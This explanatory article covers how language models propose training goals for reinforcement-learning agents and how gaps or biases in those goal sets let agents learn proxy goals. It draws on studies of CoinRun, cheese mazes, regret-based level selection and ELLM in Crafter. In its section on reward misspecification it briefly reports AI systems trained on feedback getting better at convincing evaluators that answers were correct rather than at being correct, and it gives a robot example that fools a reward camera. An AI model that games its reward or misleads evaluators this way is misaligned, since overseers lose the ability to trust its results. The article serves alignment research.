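# Coverage and bias of goal sets proposed by language models for agent training

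## What is a goal proposer, and what is a proxy goal?

A goal proposer is a language model, or a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text), that suggests, selects or relabels training goals for an agent, such as a video game character or a robot arm. Researchers have built goal proposers since at least 2022, mostly because an agent in a large world could practise far more tasks than anyone has time to write down. The agent's goal set consists of all the goals it meets in training and how often it meets each one.

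A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but to different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that has learned a proxy can look well trained until its environment changes. Training on many varied goals should make an agent less likely to learn a proxy, because a proxy that fits one goal will often conflict with another. It is much less clear how much this helps when a single language model has chosen all the goals.

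### Rewards, goals and relabeling

A household robot can learn to put a cup on a tray through reinforcement learning, without anyone programming its movements. At each step, the robot (the agent) observes the state of the kitchen, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The designer writes the reward function that determines this number, which could be 1 when the cup is on the tray and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a stop. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting slightly less. The return is written Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

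A robot that can only put cups on trays is not very useful, so designers often train a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the current goal as an input alongside the state. The same network can then take goals such as "put the cup on the tray" and "open the fridge", each with its own reward function.

Rewards like these are scarce at the start of training. An untrained robot waves its arm around, never gets the cup near the tray, receives zero reward and learns almost nothing. Hindsight relabeling addresses this by labeling recorded behaviour with a goal it happened to achieve, then training on it as an example of that goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further right. In the same way, an attempt that leaves the cup beside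 the toaster is a valid demonstration of how to put a cup beside the toaster.

The gain from relabeling can be large. In one test, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a random target pattern by flipping one bit per action, with a penalty at every step until the pattern matched. A standard learning algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabeling and 50 with it. Relabeling changes only the description, not the recorded behaviour or the kitchen where it took place.

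### Why designers let a language model choose

In most systems, designers define the goals and matching reward functions by hand, as Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. Hand-written lists of goals tend to be short. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) had 80,000 demonstrations of a robot in an office kitchen, but the people steering it had used only 551 structured commands. A good list would also have to change as the agent improves, since a task that is too hard at first may later become trivial.

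An older approach does without a list and rewards the agent for novelty. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the error in their own predictions of what would happen next. With the better of the two main variants, agents that never saw the score beat random play in 75% of the Atari games in the study. The researchers suspected that this was partly because game designers lay out levels so that new things tend to lead the player onward.

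They then built a case where seeking novelty doesn't help. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the agent could never predict the next channel, the television never stopped being surprising. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents did learn to reach the goal reliably if they trained for long enough.

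Homes contain many similar distractions for an agent that seeks novelty. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that works through every possible arrangement of the furniture. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example, an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware, to criticize a different measure, learning progress, which is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. The agent can get better at each new arrangement, so a system that looks only for learning progress will keep proposing more of them.

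Neither measure contains any notion of what is worth doing. A language model plausibly does contain one, because its training text consists largely of people writing about what they do and care about. Colas and colleagues treat the model as a "(crude) model of human interests, biases and common-sense", which is a fair description of the bargain, biases included. Five systems have made it in different ways:

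- ELLM, by Du and colleagues, describes the agent's current state to a language model, asks for goals, and rewards the agent when its behaviour resembles one of them.
- OMNI, by Zhang and colleagues, measures which tasks the agent is currently learning and has a language model pick out those that people would find interesting.
- Voyager, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, has GPT-4 propose tasks in the game Minecraft, write programs to carry them out and check the result, without training any network.
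- LMA3, by Colas and colleagues, uses a language model to propose goals in a text-based kitchen, to describe what the agent achieved and to decide whether it succeeded.
- DIAL, by Xiao and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to attach new instructions to recorded robot demonstrations, from which a policy then learns by imitation.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of a proxy goal uses a platform game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, a coin sits at the far right, and obstacles in between kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, so memorising a sequence of moves does not help.

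Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

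A raw success rate can hide this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at staying alive.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, even though its training reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralization because the agent lost its ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully. It kept receiving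 negative rewards that it could observe, and scored worse than if it had done nothing.

"Goal" has two senses here. A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as an input, such as a sentence. A proxy goal describes what the behaviour achieves, and under Shah and colleagues' definition it need not correspond to anything represented inside the network. For example, if the tray has always stood at the left end of the counter, a robot told to "put the cup on the tray" can pursue the proxy "put the cup at the left end of the counter".

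Proxies of this sort come from gaps in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing situations, in which pursuing the proxy ("go to the corner") earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. The proxy can survive if these situations are rare enough in training, and the paper defines "rare enough" precisely.

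In CoinRun, the training levels already varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but this did not teach the agent to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues wrote that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. The amount of variation needed differs between environments, however. In a maze experiment, the same researchers varied the position of a piece of cheese within a patch around the upper right corner, and the agent kept navigating by location until the patch was quite large.

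It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. The CoinRun network had two parts, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how promising a situation is, and they learned different proxies. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, yet when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach one coloured object, or two in succession. A single score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach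 more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences learned from the first training object also persisted through training on the second. These agents did not receive their goals as instructions, but if the result carries over to agents that do, the order in which a proposer gives out goals matters as well as their variety.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Reward misspecification looks similar from outside but has a different cause: the training reward itself favors something other than what was intended. Suppose the tray robot gets its reward from an overhead camera and learns to hold the cup between the camera and the tray, which earns the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a real case in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing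 correct ones.

One way to tell the two faults apart is to score the odd behaviour with the training reward. A robot that fools the camera scores high, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores low, because its reward function was correct. Moving the coin during training would have exposed the agent's mistake. The two faults need different fixes. Training in more situations does not help if the reward function rewards the wrong thing in them, and a more careful reward function would have changed nothing in CoinRun. A system in which the language model also judges success can have both faults at once.

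### Many goals from one source

A robot that only practises "put the cup on the tray" may learn to take whatever it is holding to the tray. If it also practises "put the cup on the shelf", that habit starts to lower its reward. With hundreds of such goals, the hope is that any single proxy will fail somewhere in training. Du and colleagues also want diverse goals, but because a wide spread makes it more likely that one goal resembles the behaviour someone will later want.

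Training on many goals may not remove a proxy goal, because a goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input and can learn a separate habit for each one. Suppose the goal is to put the cup on the tray, and the tray is always at the left end of the counter. The policy can learn to put the cup at the left end of the counter instead, and adding goals about shelves and fridges won't correct this. Training has to include situations where the tray is somewhere else.

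Training can vary the goals without varying the situations, or the reverse. LMA3 can express almost any goal that fits into a sentence, but every episode starts in the same kitchen with the same ingredients. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to steer training in the survival game Craftax. Its 256 tasks differ only in their goal, and although the game's world varies, the choice of goal doesn't affect how. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead prompts the model to write code that changes the game world along with the task. Changing only the situations can also correct an agent's behavior. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples among monsters, with shields for protection, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were nearly always around, and in longer episodes the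 agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this without adding a new goal.

Goals can affect which situations an agent encounters. A robot that has to empty the cupboards ends up in kitchens it would never otherwise see. So it matters which goals the proposer produces, and a goal set can fall short in two ways. Coverage is the share of relevant goals and situations that the set reaches. Bias is a systematic lean towards some kinds of goal and away from others. A set of a thousand kitchen goals, nine hundred of them about cooking, is heavily biased but may still cover everything that matters. Another set might divide its goals evenly between cooking, cleaning and storage but never include moving the tray. A blind spot is a missing goal that the proposer would not produce however often it was prompted. In practice, a strong enough bias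 has nearly the same effect as a gap in coverage. For example, OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of a task that the model labels boring by 0.001, so the task stays on the list but the agent hardly ever encounters it.

Goals that all come from one model may share its gaps. If ten people each write a hundred goals, they will catch some of one another's oversights, but a model that writes a thousand may repeat its own. Favouring common-sense goals could make this worse. ELLM favours goals that people are likely to care about, such as drinking water rather than walking into lava, to keep the agent from spending its time on nonsense. But some goals that would expose a proxy also look like nonsense. For example, "Put the tray on a chair, then put the cup on it" is a strange request for a kitchen robot, but it would immediately show whether the robot had learned anything about trays.

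## When does a larger set of goals rule out a proxy goal?

Training improves the kitchen robot's average reward, which a single episode with the tray on a chair would barely change. The share of such episodes in training therefore matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derived a condition on that share, using the example of the mouse that should look for cheese but may learn to run to a corner.

### Levels that separate two goals

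In this setting, the environment is a collection of levels. A level is one complete version of the environment. For the mouse, a level consists of one arrangement of walls, one starting square and one place for the cheese. The return in any level lies between 0 and 1.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, for example, a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner earns the full reward. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some constant C. If the cheese is on the far side of the maze, the mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing. The definition doesn't require every proxy-optimal policy to fall short, because a mouse may run over the cheese on its way to the corner and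 lose nothing.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun training, α was exactly 0 because the coin never moved.

Finally, real training stops before the policy is optimal, so the theory allows any policy whose average return in training is within some slack, ε, of the best possible average. Nobody can determine ε from a training run, although longer training should make it smaller.

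The theory concerns one intended goal and many levels, whereas a goal proposer supplies many goals. It still applies if the instruction counts as part of the level. "Put the cup on the tray" and "open the fridge" are then two different levels, even in the same kitchen. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) applies automatic environment design to such pairs of tasks and levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single goal per environment in their experiments.

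### Why a near-optimal policy can have the wrong goal

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. If α ≤ ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, where its return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, the policy maximizes the proxy's return, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that is bad for the intended goal. By definition, it loses no return on the intended goal in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss over training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε. After deployment, it loses more than C in each of a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

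Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one of 200 training mazes (α = 0.005). A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.005 in average return. If the best possible average is 0.9, this mouse scores at least 0.895, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best could produce it. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, and running there lowers the return by more than 0.8 each time, the same mouse scores below 0.1.

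A proxy that is only mildly wrong is harder to rule out. If following it reduces the return by an average of L in distinguishing levels, it reduces the overall return by αL, and it stops being near-optimal only when αL exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, a proxy that loses the entire return in those levels is ruled out once α exceeds 1%, but one that loses a fifth of the return is ruled out only once α exceeds 5%.

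When α = 0, the condition in Theorem 1 holds even for ε = 0, so perfect training does not rule out the proxy. This happens if every goal that would expose the proxy falls in the goal proposer's blind spot.

The condition does not include the size of the goal set. Suppose a set has 1,000 equally frequent goals, five of which involve a tray that has moved, so that α is again 0.005. Another thousand goals about shelves, drawers and dishcloths, all in kitchens where the tray is at the left end of the counter, would create no distinguishing situations and so would not penalize the proxy. If all 2,000 goals get equal practice, α falls to 0.0025, which halves the penalty for following the proxy.

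The extra goals could still help in ways the theory leaves out. Some, such as "carry the tray to the table", might move the tray as a side effect, which would raise α. Others, such as "wash the tray", would require the network to recognize trays, and after that "go to the tray" might be no harder to learn than "go to the left end of the counter".

Theorem 1 shows only that a proxy-pursuing policy can be near-optimal. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, it does not determine which near-optimal policy a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they depend on simpler features or yield reward more often along the way. Brown and Young predicted an agent's later preferences from its training history, using a model with a few hidden numbers that change during training in whichever direction increases reward. They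 also found that when two successive training goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent came to value the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Moving the tray only late in training might therefore achieve less than moving it from the start, even at the same overall α.

### Moving the tray and changing the instruction

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definitions cover two kinds of proxy goal that need different remedies. The distinction is not theirs, but it follows from which situations would be distinguishing for each kind.

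One kind of proxy goal replaces an object with its usual location, such as "go to the corner" in place of "go to the cheese", or "go to the left end of the counter" in place of "go to the tray". The policy may follow its instructions correctly in every other respect. Pursuing this proxy reduces reward only when the cheese or the tray is moved.

The other sort of proxy goal is "do what is usual here and ignore the instruction". Suppose the instruction is always to put a cup on the tray when the robot sees a tray, and always to load the dishwasher when it sees an open one. The robot can then succeed every time without using the instruction. Moving the tray around does not help, since a policy that finds the tray wherever it is and ignores the instruction still earns full reward. The proxy loses reward when training includes a different goal in the same scene, such as "put the tray in the cupboard".

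In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how much success a policy loses by ignoring instructions. They trained a small robot policy with and without language input on four suites of ten simulated tasks. In the suite where several goals share one scene, removing the instruction cut success from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a random choice among ten tasks would give. In the other suites, success fell by at most 11.2 percentage points. On a separate benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, where the scene already identifies the task, the policy without instructions did slightly better in the uncluttered setting, succeeding 78.5% of the time against 75.8%.

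These results show that in most of these task sets a robot had little to gain from following the instructions, so α for the ignore-the-instruction proxy was small. They do not show that the version with language ignored it. The small α may help explain why four trained policies in Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Encoded but Not in Control*, mostly went for the usual object when the instruction named another one in the same scene.

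More data of the same kind is a weak remedy. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied a robot dataset with over a million episodes that consists of many separately collected parts, each with its own camera positions and tasks. They modelled the problem with a dataset in two equal halves that share no viewpoints and no tasks, although within each half any task can occur with any viewpoint. They then measured how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The measure, normalized mutual information, comes out as

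4 / (D + 4),

where D is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two halves, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each half, D is 0 and the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With eight equally common tasks and eight viewpoints in each half, D is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25. With 1,024 of each, it is about 0.09.

The measure falls only because its denominator grows. Viewpoint and task still share exactly one bit of information, because the viewpoint always reveals which half of the dataset an episode came from and so rules out half of the tasks. Removing that bit requires the halves to overlap, so Xing and colleagues recommend showing the same objects and tasks from several viewpoints. This matters for any proposer that fits its goals to the scene. If a language model suggests only cooking in kitchens and only folding in laundry rooms, each room reveals which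 family of goals to expect, however many goals the model suggests.

### How rare is too rare?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze environments, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In each one they could control the exact share of distinguishing levels, α, which they varied from 0.00001 to 0.1. As a baseline they used domain randomization, which trains on levels drawn at random from a fixed mix. They then tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

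| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

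Below these shares, performance on distinguishing levels dropped, but the mice were still competent. They did well in the usual levels, and in the distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than there were chests.

A 1% share can contain many examples. The Cheese in the Corner runs lasted 200 million steps, with a fresh batch of mazes every 128 steps in each of 256 parallel copies, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. At α = 0.01, the mouse would have met roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, but under random sampling it still learned to go to the corner.

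CoinRun seems to have a lower threshold than the mazes, since moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough. Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller nonzero share, so the threshold could be well below 2%. The maze figures are also rough and can shift with several factors.

How hard a proxy is to rule out depends heavily on how conspicuous it is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees several grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The researchers marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn about. When they marked the dish on only one grid, even random sampling was fairly robust at small values of α. Random sampling did significantly worse when they added more copies of the dish grid. The 1% in the table therefore partly reflects a design choice, and a more conspicuous proxy could need a larger share.

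Longer training helps a little. At α = 0.001 in the same environment, random sampling gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theory, in which more training means a smaller ε. Extra training helped less at lower values of α, and even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

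The effect also depends on where the distinguishing situations lie. Shah and colleagues found in their version of CoinRun that placing every training coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. This is encouraging for a model that proposes conventional goals, because small, ordinary changes might be as effective as strange ones. The maze results are less encouraging. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the displaced cheese to a patch around the corner, random sampling did badly in tests with the cheese anywhere, whatever the size of the patch.

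### Picking levels by regret

A designer who knows the proxy goal can manually add levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, but designers usually don't know the proxy. Searching for levels with high regret can find these levels without identifying the proxy first. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the search will lead to mazes that expose the proxy.

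Minimax regret turns this into a training objective. A program called the adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on the intended goal after deployment, for any mix of levels from the same space. This result does not depend on the original training share α.

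Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. In the earlier example, the corner-seeking mouse lost at most 0.005 on average because its strategy failed in only one maze in 200. The adversary can choose that kind of maze every time, which raises the mouse's loss to more than 0.8, far above any reasonable ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels must be near-optimal for minimax regret.

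Choosing the levels with the lowest return does not work, because some mazes have walls all around the cheese and every policy scores zero in them. When the adversary minimized return in Cheese in the Corner, these unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the levels it stored in most runs, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes. Mice trained this way did badly even in the usual levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem, because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is also zero, so the regret is zero.

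The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose that a cup is behind one of two identical cupboard doors. Any policy will sometimes open the wrong door, but regret is measured against a policy that always guesses right, so some regret remains however well the agent does. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how, once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound on regret, the adversary picks only levels where regret cannot fall further. A proxy goal that causes less regret than this unavoidable amount could then survive.

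Two practical methods approximate the adversary. PLR (prioritized level replay) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. It sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and estimates the policy's regret on them, and otherwise trains on stored levels and updates their estimates. Only levels with high regret stay in the store, so distinguishing levels can take up a much larger share of training than α. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square.

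In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods produced agents that learned the intended goal at α = 0.01, where random sampling failed. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each maze. It was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.00001. At that share, the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes in an entire Cheese in the Corner run, but ACCEL could multiply them by copying. The regret-based runs took about twice as long as random sampling because the methods also have to try out levels they do not train on. Some of the trained mice still missed the cheese in certain parts of the maze.

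At α = 0, the generator produces no distinguishing levels, so PLR cannot replay any. The main version of ACCEL could not create them either, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. In a further experiment, edits could put the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

The same should hold for proposed goals. If a language model suggests "put the tray on a chair" once in 100,000 attempts, a system that detects high regret could in principle turn that one suggestion into a substantial part of training. If the model never suggests anything similar, choosing better among its suggestions will not help. Some other process has to move the tray, without relying on the model to pick worthwhile goals.

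### When the regret estimate or the reward is wrong

Computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. In a plain maze, this means finding a shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it meant comparing 21,600 collection orders for each maze. No such calculation is available for a real kitchen, so practical methods estimate regret. The estimate in these experiments was the highest return the agent had achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

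Estimating regret from the agent's highest return so far fails when the agent has never done well in a level, because that return is then far below what is possible and the estimated regret is close to zero. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse there than random sampling, and its copying and editing of levels apparently made its results worse than PLR's. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their new estimate did better in their tests, especially in larger environments.

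*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability instead of regret, defined as p(1 − p) for a level that the agent solves with probability p. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. This looks risky for finding proxy goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner almost never finds cheese on the far side of the maze, so p is close to 0 there and learnability is too, even though the level's true regret is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization, and suggested it might help to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing levels. Given its definition, learnability would favor those levels mainly where the mouse already finds the cheese some of the time.

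Even a perfect regret estimate depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels, which are the rare cases a designer is least likely to have checked. Suppose a camera pointed at the left end of the counter decides whether the cup is on the tray. When someone moves the tray, a robot earns full reward for putting the cup down in the old place and nothing for correctly following the tray. Extra episodes with a moved tray would then teach the proxy. Choosing levels by regret would make this worse, because the robot that behaves as intended would show its largest regret in these episodes, and the adversary would select more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in such cases and leave unreliable rewards to future work, but that assumption may not hold when a language model judges success.

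## Which goals does ELLM suggest, and which does it miss?

In ELLM, a language model almost entirely determines what an agent practises. During the first phase of training, the agent gets no reward from its environment and is rewarded only for doing something the model has just suggested, so it earns nothing for reaching a goal the model never suggests. Du and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation, now long outdated, but they also sorted and counted the suggestions, including the bad ones.

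### From a suggestion to a reward

Most of the experiments took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that Hafner (2021) modelled on Minecraft and described in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has 22 achievements, from drinking water to collecting a diamond. In the original game, a single action attacks a zombie or drinks from a lake, depending on what the agent is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with separate verb-noun pairs, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. Many of the new actions, such as drinking a furnace, make no sense and could be ruled out by common sense.

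Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with a cow and a plant nearby, and has already attacked a cow in this episode. One step of ELLM then goes like this:

1. A hand-written program, the state captioner, describes the scene in words: the agent sees a tree, a plant and a cow, and is facing the tree.
2. Codex, a language model trained on code, receives this description along with a list of eight verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" Say it answers "chop tree", "attack cow" and "eat plant".
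3. ELLM deletes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in this episode, here "attack cow".
4. The agent chops the tree. A second program, the transition captioner, describes what happened as "chop tree".
5. A smaller language model turns the caption and the remaining goals into vectors, which point in similar directions when sentences have similar meanings. ELLM then compares the caption with each goal.
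6. "Chop tree" matches the caption perfectly, with a similarity of 1, so the agent gets a reward of 1. For the rest of the episode, ELLM deletes "chop tree" from the suggestions.

In symbols, let c be the caption of what happened, g_1 to g_k the remaining goals, E(x) the vector for a sentence x, and T a threshold. The reward is

r = max_i Δ(c, g_i) if this maximum is above T, and r = 0 otherwise,

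where Δ is the cosine similarity:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

With these hand-written captions, T was 0.99, so a goal had to match the caption almost word for word. The deletion in step 3 was essential because without it, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else.

The question to Codex is open-ended, so the answer can be anything that fits into a sentence. For their second environment, a simulated house, Du and colleagues used yes/no questions instead. A program lists every possible goal and asks the model about each one, and ELLM keeps those for which the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". This only works if someone can list the goals in advance, but it prevents ELLM from missing a goal merely because the model never generated it.

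### What Codex suggested in Crafter

Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions into four groups, and did the same for the goals that actually earned the agent a reward.

| Kind of suggestion | Examples | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree, place plant | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass, attack plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
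| Impossible in the game | Make wood, place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

The game filters out the impossible suggestions and nearly all of those that are out of context, because the agent can't carry them out. It doesn't filter out nonsensical ones, because ELLM counts an action as done if the agent attempts it in front of the right object. Trying to mine grass, for example, earns a reward whether or not it has any effect. Almost a third of the goals that shaped the agent's behaviour were nonsensical.

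Codex suggested only 51 distinct actions, of which 15 (29%) were good, so the 64.9% in the table must reflect how often it repeated the good ones. The agent earned rewards for ten of the 15, and six of those ten were in the worked examples that the researchers had written for the prompt.

Codex didn't depend entirely on those examples. In a follow-up, the prompt contained nine written rules and only two example goals. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals now went against common sense, but the agent did about as well in pretraining as before.

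With the original prompt, the agent unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. It unlocked 9 when an "oracle" suggested every valid goal that fit the scene, and averaged no more than 3 with any of the novelty-seeking methods. One of those methods rewarded the agent for the first use of any verb on any object, sensible or not. Its goal set was far wider than ELLM's, but the agent unlocked less than half as many achievements with it. When training is limited, a goal set can evidently be too wide as well as too narrow.

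The Crafter runs also hint that agents could learn to ignore their instructions. Du and colleagues trained some agents with the current goals as an input and others without, and the input made no significant difference during pretraining. They thought that agents without it might be inferring the goals from the context. This is plausible, because Codex bases its suggestions on the scene, so similar scenes produce similar goals, and achieving any one of them earns a reward. Such training does little to penalize an agent for doing what is usual in a scene and ignoring the instruction. However, the agents with goal inputs had learned something from them, because they did best on average when the researchers later gave them the subgoals for seven new tasks.

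### The missing wood pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. In Crafter this is a costly omission, because so much else depends on that tool. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) wrote out the game's dependencies in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, and from the wood pickaxe they run as follows:

- The wood pickaxe lets the player collect stone and coal.
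- With stone, the player can place a stone, build a furnace, and make a stone pickaxe and a stone sword.
- The stone pickaxe lets the player collect iron.
- With iron, coal, wood and a furnace, the player can make an iron pickaxe and an iron sword.
- The iron pickaxe lets the player collect a diamond.

Ten of the 22 achievements require a wood pickaxe, and making the pickaxe is itself an achievement, so an agent that never makes one can reach at most 11. Those 11 involve gathering wood and saplings, building a table, making a wood sword, growing plants, eating, drinking, sleeping and fighting.

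An agent might still make a wood pickaxe by accident, but ELLM would not reward it for doing so. Codex did suggest mining stone, which requires a pickaxe, but ELLM checked only the action and the object in front of the agent. It therefore sometimes rewarded the agent for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which weakened the agent's incentive to make one.

The missing pickaxe doesn't explain all of ELLM's shortfall. ELLM averaged 6 achievements, well below the ceiling of 11, and even the oracle, which wasn't missing the pickaxe, reached only 9. The agents also rarely learned to make wood swords, which don't require a pickaxe. A better learner would have come closer to the ceiling, so the missing pickaxe would have mattered more.

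Du and colleagues attribute mistakes like this mostly to missing knowledge about the particular game. The prompt may also have contributed, since it did not name Minecraft, it listed verbs but no nouns, and neither of its examples involved making anything. Another possible reason is that a wood pickaxe never appears in a scene until someone has made one. That can only be part of the explanation, because the same is true of crafting tables, which Codex did suggest.

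A gap this early in the tree removes situations from training as well as goals. The agent never carries stone, walls itself in for the night or has to choose between iron and coal. A proxy goal whose effects would appear only in such situations therefore doesn't reduce the agent's reward during training.

### What the captions leave out

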